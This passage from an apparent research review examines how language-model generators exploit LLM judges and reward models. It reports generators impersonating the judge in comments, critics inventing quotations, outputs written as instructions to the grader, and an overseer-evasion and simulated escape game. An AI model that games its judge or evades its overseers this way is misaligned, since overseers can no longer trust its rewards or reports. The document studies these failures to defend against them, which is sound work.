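| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Got wrong, with its own answer as reference | Got wrong, with a human reference |
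|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Agreement fell sharply on questions that the judge had answered incorrectly. The judges mainly lacked the right answer, since a correct reference restored agreement on the same questions. Those questions may also be harder to grade, but that can't explain most of the drop. With a human reference, the small Qwen model could grade better than GPT-4o could without one.

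However, the reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement across the five judges was 0.69 when they were given human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers as references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. It is therefore risky to use references written by a strong model without a human check. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, they found 15 with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

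These results also show that an overall ranking is a poor guide to which model should judge, because the more accurate model differed by subject. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 46% for Llama. On the mathematics and reasoning questions, Llama scored 85% and GPT-4o 75%.

A judge that is weaker overall than a new model is also of limited use for estimating that model's accuracy. Developers can collect a few trusted labels and use them to correct the bias in a large number of the judge's verdicts. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no such correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

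### The capability gap as an explanation

When a generator learns to exploit its judge, the damage might depend on the gap between the two models' abilities or only on the judge's quality. If the gap matters, developers have to improve the judge each time the generator improves. Otherwise, a good enough judge could keep working for several successive generators.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide a way to reason about the gap. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from evading its control. In one game, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role, and the overseer's chance of winning is

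$$P(\text{overseer wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{opponent}}-E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then fitted each role's rating to the models' general ability. They expect the rating to be flat below some minimum ability, to rise in a straight line above it, and to level off once more ability no longer helps. On the rising part, the difference between the ratings is

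$$E_{\text{overseer}}-E_{\text{opponent}}=c+m_{1}\,g_{\text{overseer}}-m_{2}\,g_{\text{opponent}}$$

where *g* is general ability, *c* is a constant, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the slopes for the two roles. If the slopes are equal, only the gap in general ability matters. If *m*<sub>2</sub> is zero, the opponent's ability drops out and only the overseer's matters.

This framework allows both patterns, and Engels and colleagues' results vary by game. In debates, where a judge decides between two models arguing opposite sides, the judge's rating rose with ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. A simulated escape from a fictional AI company gave a similar result. In the game with flawed programs, the opponents' ratings rose steeply while the overseers' barely changed. But the more capable opponents won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, and they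 were no better at concealing working flaws. Engels and colleagues did not train any model against its overseer in these experiments, which is when exploitation becomes a serious problem.

### Training against a judge that the generator overtakes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a generator in this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is reinforcement learning with an LLM judge.) The generator was a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept frozen. The problems resembled those of AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Without seeing the correct answer, the judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share in the generator's favour.

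The judge model could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself, and the generator began slightly below that. Training with this judge's rewards raised the generator's accuracy to a peak of 72.6%. So a judge can train a generator to solve more problems than the judge can, which supports the argument from checking. But as training continued, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

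$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *c* and *d* are the same for wrong answers. A perfect judge gets 1 and random verdicts average 0. A judge that accepts four of five right answers and two of five wrong ones gets about 0.41. The coefficient fell steadily as the generator learned to get wrong answers accepted, for example by adding comments in which it impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments also shrank, from about 3,000 words to 500.

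The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and exploitation began sooner. This result fits the gap account and the other account equally well, because the change both made the judge worse and widened the gap.

### How much debate helped

Kenton and colleagues added a critic to protect the judge. After the generator writes a solution, the critic writes a short argument against it, and the judge reads both. If the generator's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*. The same model plays both roles and learns from both, so the critic improves along with the generator.

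With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training with correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with correct answers. Preventing the collapse in accuracy is more useful than the gain of only two points, because developers without gold labels can't tell when to stop training.

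Some of that stability may have come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. Either change could have delayed exploitation even if the critic's arguments were useless.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error fully. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and it invented quotations when paired with the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues cite similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in which critics misled the judge with spurious objections and exploitation got worse.

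A second round of argument, in which the generator answers the critic, helped only the weakened judge. With this extra round, the generator's accuracy nearly matched what the standard judge achieved with a critic alone. A stronger model's arguments can thus partly make up for a judge's weakness. But when the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions correctly itself.

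The task may have removed some of the advantage of checking. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer. A judge that found a flaw might therefore still have had to work out the answer itself.

### Twelve pairs of generators and judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the effect of the gap between generator and judge from the effect of the judge's quality by pairing different generators with different judges. Wang trained Qwen2.5 generators with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with no KL penalty. The judges came from three developers and ranged from 0.6B to 8B parameters. Each judge saw the problem and the solution and answered "Yes" or "No" without writing out any reasoning. The reward came from the relative probabilities of the two words.

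Before training, Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of right answers. The depth of exploitation is then

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR<sub>0</sub> is the false-positive rate at the start and FPR is the rate later in training. If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, *h* is about 0.37. A value of 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the judge's AUC at the start and the average depth over steps 101 to 150.

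| Judge | AUC, 0.5B generator | Depth | AUC, 1.5B generator | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 0.677 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 0.808 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 0.873 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 0.697 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | | |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | | |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | | |
| Qwen3 0.6B | | | 0.702 | 0.98 |

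Judges with a higher AUC were exploited less deeply. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.69 across the 12 pairs, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Wang measured the gap as the judge's AUC minus the generator's accuracy, after putting both on a logarithmic scale of odds:

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

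The 3B Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40 over the 0.5B generator, which solved 33% of test problems. The 7B judge had a gap of 1.49 over the 1.5B generator, which solved 61%. The 3B judge's depth reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner despite its larger gap, which suggests that the gap does not govern the harm.

Even so, the data can't formally separate the two explanations. Wang used only two generators. For each one, the gap is the AUC on another scale minus a constant, so the two measures rank its judges identically and can differ only in comparisons between the generators. AUC also depends on the generator as well as the judge. All four judges that graded both generators had a lower AUC on the stronger one's answers.

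AUC also leaves much of the difference in final depth unexplained. With the 0.5B generator, the three judges of 7B to 8B parameters had similar AUCs, between 0.83 and 0.89, but their final depths were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. The Qwen judge held out best and is from the generator's own family, so these results don't support choosing a judge from a different family.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

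The gap account predicts the most harm when the judge is weaker than the generator, but Wang barely tested that case. Only one of the 12 pairs had a judge smaller than the generator, and that 0.6B judge solved 58.5% of the test problems, almost as many as the 1.5B generator. It was exploited about as deeply as the 1.5B judge, but exploitation of the 1.5B judge was already so close to the maximum that a worse judge could hardly have shown a difference. Kenton and colleagues' generator did overtake its judge, but they tried only one generator and two strengths of one judge model.

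The generators also differed in how much they improved. Kenton and colleagues' generator became much better at mathematics before it began to exploit the judge. In Wang's runs, average accuracy on test problems never rose by more than four points, and it fell with the weaker judges. When correct answers were the reward, the 0.5B generator still made no clear gain, but the 1.5B generator gained 5.4 points, so the judges were at least part of the reason for its lack of progress.

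Another difference is that Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could reason at length, while Wang's judges had to give a verdict immediately. Wang's larger judges may therefore have accepted errors that they could have found if they had been allowed to reason first. Wang recorded the number of problems a judge could solve for only two of the judges, so the results don't show how much inability to solve the problems contributed to the judges' mistakes.

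To decide between the accounts, researchers would need several generators, some weaker and some stronger than each judge, and judges with equal AUC on different generators' answers. Wang cites one earlier study of creative writing in which Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both models and found that the reward model's size mattered most.

### What a judge passes on to new questions

AUC and the false-positive rate measure how well a judge grades the answers it is shown, but the trained generator has to answer new questions without the judge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 814 training runs to find out which of the judge's strengths and errors affect those answers.

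They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected reward only if the judge is more likely than not to accept. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 different ones for testing. The main judges were five open models of 8B to 13B parameters that were not given the correct answers. For comparison, other runs used an answer key, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or a judge that was given the correct answer.

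When judges gave verdicts on single answers, the generator memorized the individual mistakes that were rewarded, with little effect on other questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own generator's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Correct verdicts barely carried over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained generator with the untrained one, sampling 32 answers per question from the untrained one. They counted its response as "I don't know" on the questions where the samples agreed least, at the same rate as the trained generator said it. On a scale where 100 means every answer is right, generators trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those whose judge saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above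 it. Neither gain was statistically clear. Across these runs, the judge's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Reinforcement learning can only select among answers the generator already gives, and the judge isn't available to help select them on new questions.

### Eleven rejections and a lost category

Errors about a whole kind of question did carry over. Yue and Vance's list has 270 capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, none of which appeared in training. Llama originally knew 187 of them, but after training with a strict version of the Qwen3.5-9B judge, it said "I don't know" to 98% of those 187. It still answered nearly all the questions about capitals of present-day countries.

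The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

The judge made these rejections mainly because it was strict. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it accepted about 80% of Llama's answers, including half of the wrong ones, and Llama learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-off until the judge accepted only about 35% of answers, those it gave a probability above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that accepts 35% of them must reject at least 58% of the right ones, and the harm came from which right answers this judge rejected.

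Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Yue and Vance asked the same judge to answer 1,500 questions itself from another dataset, TriviaQA. It correctly answered 67% of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer from Llama, and 81% of those on which it had rejected one from Qwen.

To confirm that the 12 verdicts caused the loss, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from a strict Mistral judge. They then changed by hand only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The table shows the share of known capitals of former states that each generator refused to give afterwards, averaged over two runs.

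| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect doesn't require an unusually strict judge. Yue and Vance repeated the test with verdicts copied from the Qwen judge at a cut-off where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Overall, it said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of test questions.

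A dozen examples could have so much influence because the training set had 142 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", and the judges accepted most right answers about present-day countries. Llama could therefore learn a simple rule that separated these countries from the others. When the researchers spread a similar number of rejections at random over all questions, Llama gave up capitals of both kinds.

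The rule Llama learned was also more extreme than the judge's behaviour. A strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former capitals and 46% of its correct answers about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the questions about former capitals and 5% of those about present-day ones.

When the researchers blocked Llama from generating the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases where it had refused to answer. Training had changed when Llama answered much more than it had changed its ability to name the capitals.

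### Why five judges did no better than one

A jury can correct a judge's wrong rejections only if the other judges accept those answers. On this dataset, when a judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the judge. Yue and Vance combined five judges from different developers by majority vote and made the jury as strict as the single judges. The jury rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two generators then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

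The jury did this although it had a higher AUC than any of its members, at 0.96 on Qwen's answers and 0.90 on Llama's. Because AUC is an average, a judge can score well on it and still treat a small category poorly. The problem may not show up in measures of the trained generator either. At the same overall rate of "I don't know", the strict judges and random rejections made generators refuse about the same number of questions they could have answered, but different ones. Developers would have to count refusals separately for each kind of question to notice the loss.

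The form of an answer also carries over to new questions, because a generator can reuse it for any question. When an artificial grader rewarded long answers, the generator gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This reuse of form may explain why impersonating the judge spread through nearly all the solutions in Kenton and colleagues' study. They also found that generators learned to persuade the judge on new problems more readily than to solve those problems.

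Yue and Vance's clearest evidence concerns short factual answers, and the two categories they found to be lost, former capitals and questions asking which country something is in, came from the same dataset. In a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so it remains open whether longer or less factual answers have the same problem. The results also varied between runs at moderate strictness. When the live Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 42% of the former capitals on average, but between 10% and 68% in individual runs.

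### Training on the generator's own majority answer

If so little of a judge's knowledge carries over to new questions, a generator might not need a judge to learn when to abstain. Before training their generator, Yue and Vance sampled 32 of its answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct during training, whether or not it was true. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

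Across two generators and three datasets, this method scored on average 0.2 points below training with the answer key, with an interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The generators refused only 9% to 11% of the former capitals. On one dataset, though, the answer key was a weak standard because it relied on matching short reference strings, which rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Four of the six Qwen runs on that dataset ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question, and Yue and Vance left those four out of the comparison.

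The method failed when most of the generator's samples agreed on a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, Qwen's majority answer reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. A threshold of 20 therefore rewarded many false answers, and scores were 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 removed the difference, but developers need some labeled questions to find the right threshold. Using Sonnet as the judge produced scores 2.0 points higher than using the majority answer, and a judge that could see the correct answers produced scores 3.1 points higher.

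## How a generator comes to exploit its judge's errors

Nearly every judge gives high scores to some bad answers. Any process that searches for high scores will find those answers along with the good ones, and a longer search will find more of them. A generator can therefore exploit its judge's errors without any intention to deceive and without any change to its parameters. The result can still look like deliberate cheating, as when Kenton and colleagues' generator wrote comments that impersonated its judge.

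*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a failure in an early prototype of an automated prompt search. One language model rated software projects from 1 to 5, and another repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The first model then returned prose with no ratings, and the software recorded a default of 3 for every project. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 with the original scores to 0.92 with the constant 3, so the software adopted the broken instructions. The search changed no model's parameters, and every component worked as specified.

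### A rare error in best-of-N

Suppose a generator's outputs fall into three groups:

| Share of outputs | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 39% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0 | 1.0 |

The judge scores 99% of outputs exactly right. But best-of-N returns a worthless output whenever the N samples include at least one, because it has the highest score. Otherwise it returns an output worth 0.8, unless all N are worth 0.5. The expected true value is therefore

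$$V(N)=0.8\,(0.99^N-0.6^N)+0.5\cdot 0.6^N$$

| N | Chance of a worthless output | Average judge's score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.93 | 0.29 |

At first, extra samples help because they make it more likely that at least one output is worth 0.8. By N = 6 that is almost certain, and after that, more samples mainly raise the chance of drawing a worthless output. The judge's average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would think the outputs were steadily improving.

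How highly the judge scores bad outputs matters more than how often it misjudges them. If the judge gave the worthless outputs 0.6 instead of 1.0, it would still misjudge 1% of outputs, but best-of-100 would almost always return an output worth 0.8.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real models and called the decline overoptimization. They used a 6B-parameter reward model as the gold standard because human labels for so many answers would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used them as judges for a 1.2B-parameter generator. Under both best-of-N and PPO, the gold score rose and then fell while the judge's score kept rising.

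They described the curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized generator and the original one. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is only 0.64 at N = 4, 3.6 at N = 100 and 10 at N = 60,000. The gold score then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where α measures the initial benefit and β the harm that builds up with distance. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and has disappeared at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

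Larger judges and more preference data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. The generator's size had less effect. A 6B generator gained less than the 1.2B one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In PPO, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on the training settings.

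Random errors in the judge's scores can't explain the decline. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality}+\text{variance of noise}}$$

With equal variances, quality rises by half a point for each one-point increase in the score, so the score exaggerates the gain but quality never falls. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among the highest scores, as in the example. Gao and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to answers unlike the judge's training data. For example, a judge might have learned that longer answers are better, and selection could then favour answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

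They thought their models too weak to manipulate a judge actively, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

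Here σ is the spread of true quality, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. With *p* at 1, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

In a test of this prediction, Qwen3 judges with 0.6B to 4B parameters chose among up to 8,192 responses, with a 70B reward model as the gold standard. The best gold score each judge could achieve grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*, as predicted. For the smallest judge, plain ln *M* fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The formula gives only a ceiling on the gold score and doesn't predict how far quality falls when optimization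 goes too far.

### Limiting the selection pressure

If true quality has a single peak, developers can try to stop there. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that, as N grows, the average true reward under best-of-N either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold, which is 6 in the example above.

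The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. If one output in 100,000 were worth 1 and the judge scored it above all others, the average true value would still peak at N = 6 and fall to about 0.01 at N = 1,000, but it would then rise to 0.63 at N = 100,000. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises, as in the original example.

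Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem in an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of responses with both judge scores and gold scores. It converts each judge score to a rank *u* between 0 and 1, estimates the true value *r(u)* at each rank, and solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

for N. The left side is the rate at which the average true reward changes as N grows, so it is zero at the peak. In the example the solution is 5.9, which rounds to 6. Developers need the gold scores only once, to find this setting.

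HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to *e*<sup>λ·score</sup>. At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and at very high λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. In the example, always taking the highest score from a very large pool would return worthless outputs almost every time. Setting λ to about 6.5 would raise the average true value to 0.69, still below the 0.74 from best-of-6.

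To test the method, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the judge's scores misleading only for the top 5%. From about N = 50, tuned soft best-of-N gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on another model's preferences. When the scores from such a judge conflicted with the gold scores throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means not using the judge.

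Limiting the pressure doesn't correct the judge's errors. In the example, no choice of N raises the average above 0.74, but a judge that scored the worthless outputs low would allow an average close to 0.8.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach lowers the scores most likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, assume that a reward model is least reliable on unusual responses, and they subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the generator's typical responses. The network does this well for familiar text and badly for unfamiliar text, so its error can serve as the penalty:

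$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{judge's score}-\lambda\cdot\text{prediction error}$$

In the example, penalizing only the worthless outputs by slightly more than 0.2 would rank them below the outputs worth 0.8, and large values of N would be safe again.

Their generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the network only on its responses to GSM8K questions, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table shows accuracy when choosing from 512 responses.

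| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% before falling to 71.5%, so the penalty prevented most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model's score worked best. These results are stronger evidence that the reward model was poor outside familiar problems than that the penalty repaired it.

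Some of the gain may come from favouring answers in the right format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 with the reward model alone and 996th with the penalty. The penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer to another question from 976th to first. The choice of features also matters. When the network learned to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy on GSM8K reached at most 74.9% with 512 responses.

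The method cannot detect a wrong answer that resembles the generator's usual output, and it will lower the score of an excellent answer that is unusual.

### What training adds

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, makes rewarded outputs more common, so they earn more reward at the next step. An error that the judge rarely makes at first can therefore come to dominate a run. Most judges have several weaknesses, however, and developers can't tell from a list of them which one a generator will exploit.

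Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that this depends on two rates. A pattern earns a reward only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. They define the product of the two rates as the pattern's exposure, which they usually express as the expected number of rewards per training step:

$$\text{exposure}=\text{responses per step}\times\text{rate of production}\times\text{rate of acceptance}$$

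With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the generator produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time receives about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the generator produces 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time receives about 0.7. The first pattern should therefore spread first, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on math problems, using seven judges that compared each response with the correct answer. They studied 14 patterns that contain no mathematical work, such as meaningless symbols, bare assertions that the answer is right, and text written as instructions to the grader. Some judges accepted certain patterns on more than 60% of problems.

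Only 19 of the untrained generator's 174,760 responses contained one of these patterns, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted them all. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore fine-tuned the generator on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers changed which pattern got which rate between seeds so that the rates didn't depend on what the judges accepted.

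The generator exploited the judge's errors in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs, and the highest production rate in only 2. Acceptance alone was better at predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all than which one would be exploited first, but its AUC of 0.937 was still below exposure's 0.974.

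Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it took hold. By the formula Lyu and colleagues fitted, the example pattern with 3.1 rewards per step would take hold at about step 90. The one with 0.7 would need more than 400 steps, and the runs lasted only 300.

The main runs were artificial in that the seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six more runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that the two rates favoured different patterns. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs, each time within the predicted range of steps.

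They also tried rejecting one pattern by rule, as a developer might do to fix a known weakness. Predictions based on exposure were right about the pattern in three of four such runs, and predictions based on acceptance were right in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had taken over before, another took over instead, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

Seeding remains the main limit on these results because it deliberately made production rates differ. In ordinary training, the rates may vary less or may correlate with the judge's preferences. Three control runs without seeded patterns showed no exploitation. The study also used a single small generator and a fixed list of patterns, and a larger generator might find others.

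### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original generator solved about 17% of the time. None occurred on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. GRPO's scaling of rewards offers an explanation. In a group of eight responses to one problem, if the judge accepts a share *q* of them, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

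If only one response is accepted, it gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if seven are accepted, each gets about 0.35. The same empty response is therefore reinforced much more strongly on problems where the generator rarely earns a reward without exploiting the judge. Early in training, an accepted exploit on a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

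The comparison within a group also explains why the first pattern doesn't always stay ahead. At the start, most responses in a group are ordinary attempts, and a pattern gains if the judge accepts it more often than those. Once one pattern fills most of the group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's rate, so another pattern can gain only if the judge accepts it more often than the dominant one. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Early exposure does little to predict these later changes, which depend more on how often the judge accepts each pattern.

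### A weakness of the pair

How exploitable a judge is depends partly on the generator. In one set of three runs, the judge was the same but the patterns were seeded in different amounts, and the pattern the judge accepted most often won only once. Testing the judge alone would have led to the same prediction for all three runs.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is an even poorer guide to whether generators will exploit it. One judge, a 1.5B DeepSeek model, had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the generator's normal responses, and a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to verify answers reached 97.9%. Yet on hard problems, generators exploited the original in only one run and the fine-tuned version in all three, because it accepted the empty patterns much more often.

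Some judges were hard to exploit with any of these patterns. xVerify, a 0.5B model trained to check answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no generator exploited it. For other judges, developers would have to sample from the generator they intend to train. To estimate the production rates, Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run.

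Such an audit finds only patterns that someone has listed. In Wang's experiments, where the judges did not have the correct answers, the generators exploited ordinary mistakes. One solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5 7B, the judge that resisted exploitation best, accepted it.

Mistakes like this occur without anyone planting them. In the early training steps, Wang's smaller generator was wrong about 77% of the time, and the 7B judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at its initial cut-off. The judge would therefore have accepted about eight wrong answers out of the 64 in each step from the start. These answers contain many different mistakes, and nobody has tested whether exposure can predict which mistakes will spread. A penalty for unfamiliar text would probably miss most of these answers, because they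 look like the generator's normal ones.

In one extreme case, with a 1B OLMo judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100% in 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

A rise in accuracy during training can also be misleading. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairs, accuracy on the training batches rose at first. Wang checked four of these pairs on test problems after 50 steps. With the 1.5B generator and the 3B Qwen judge, accuracy had risen by 23 points when the generator sampled its answers, but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most probable token. In all four pairs, training had mainly concentrated the samples on answers the generator already favoured. This also happened early in training when the reward was based on the correct answer, so it isn't a sign of exploitation, but it doesn't show that the generator has learned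 to solve more problems.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Both studies used small judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are more reliable on open-ended requests, which have no correct answer. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, then used the Qwen3 judges to train three generators with GRPO.

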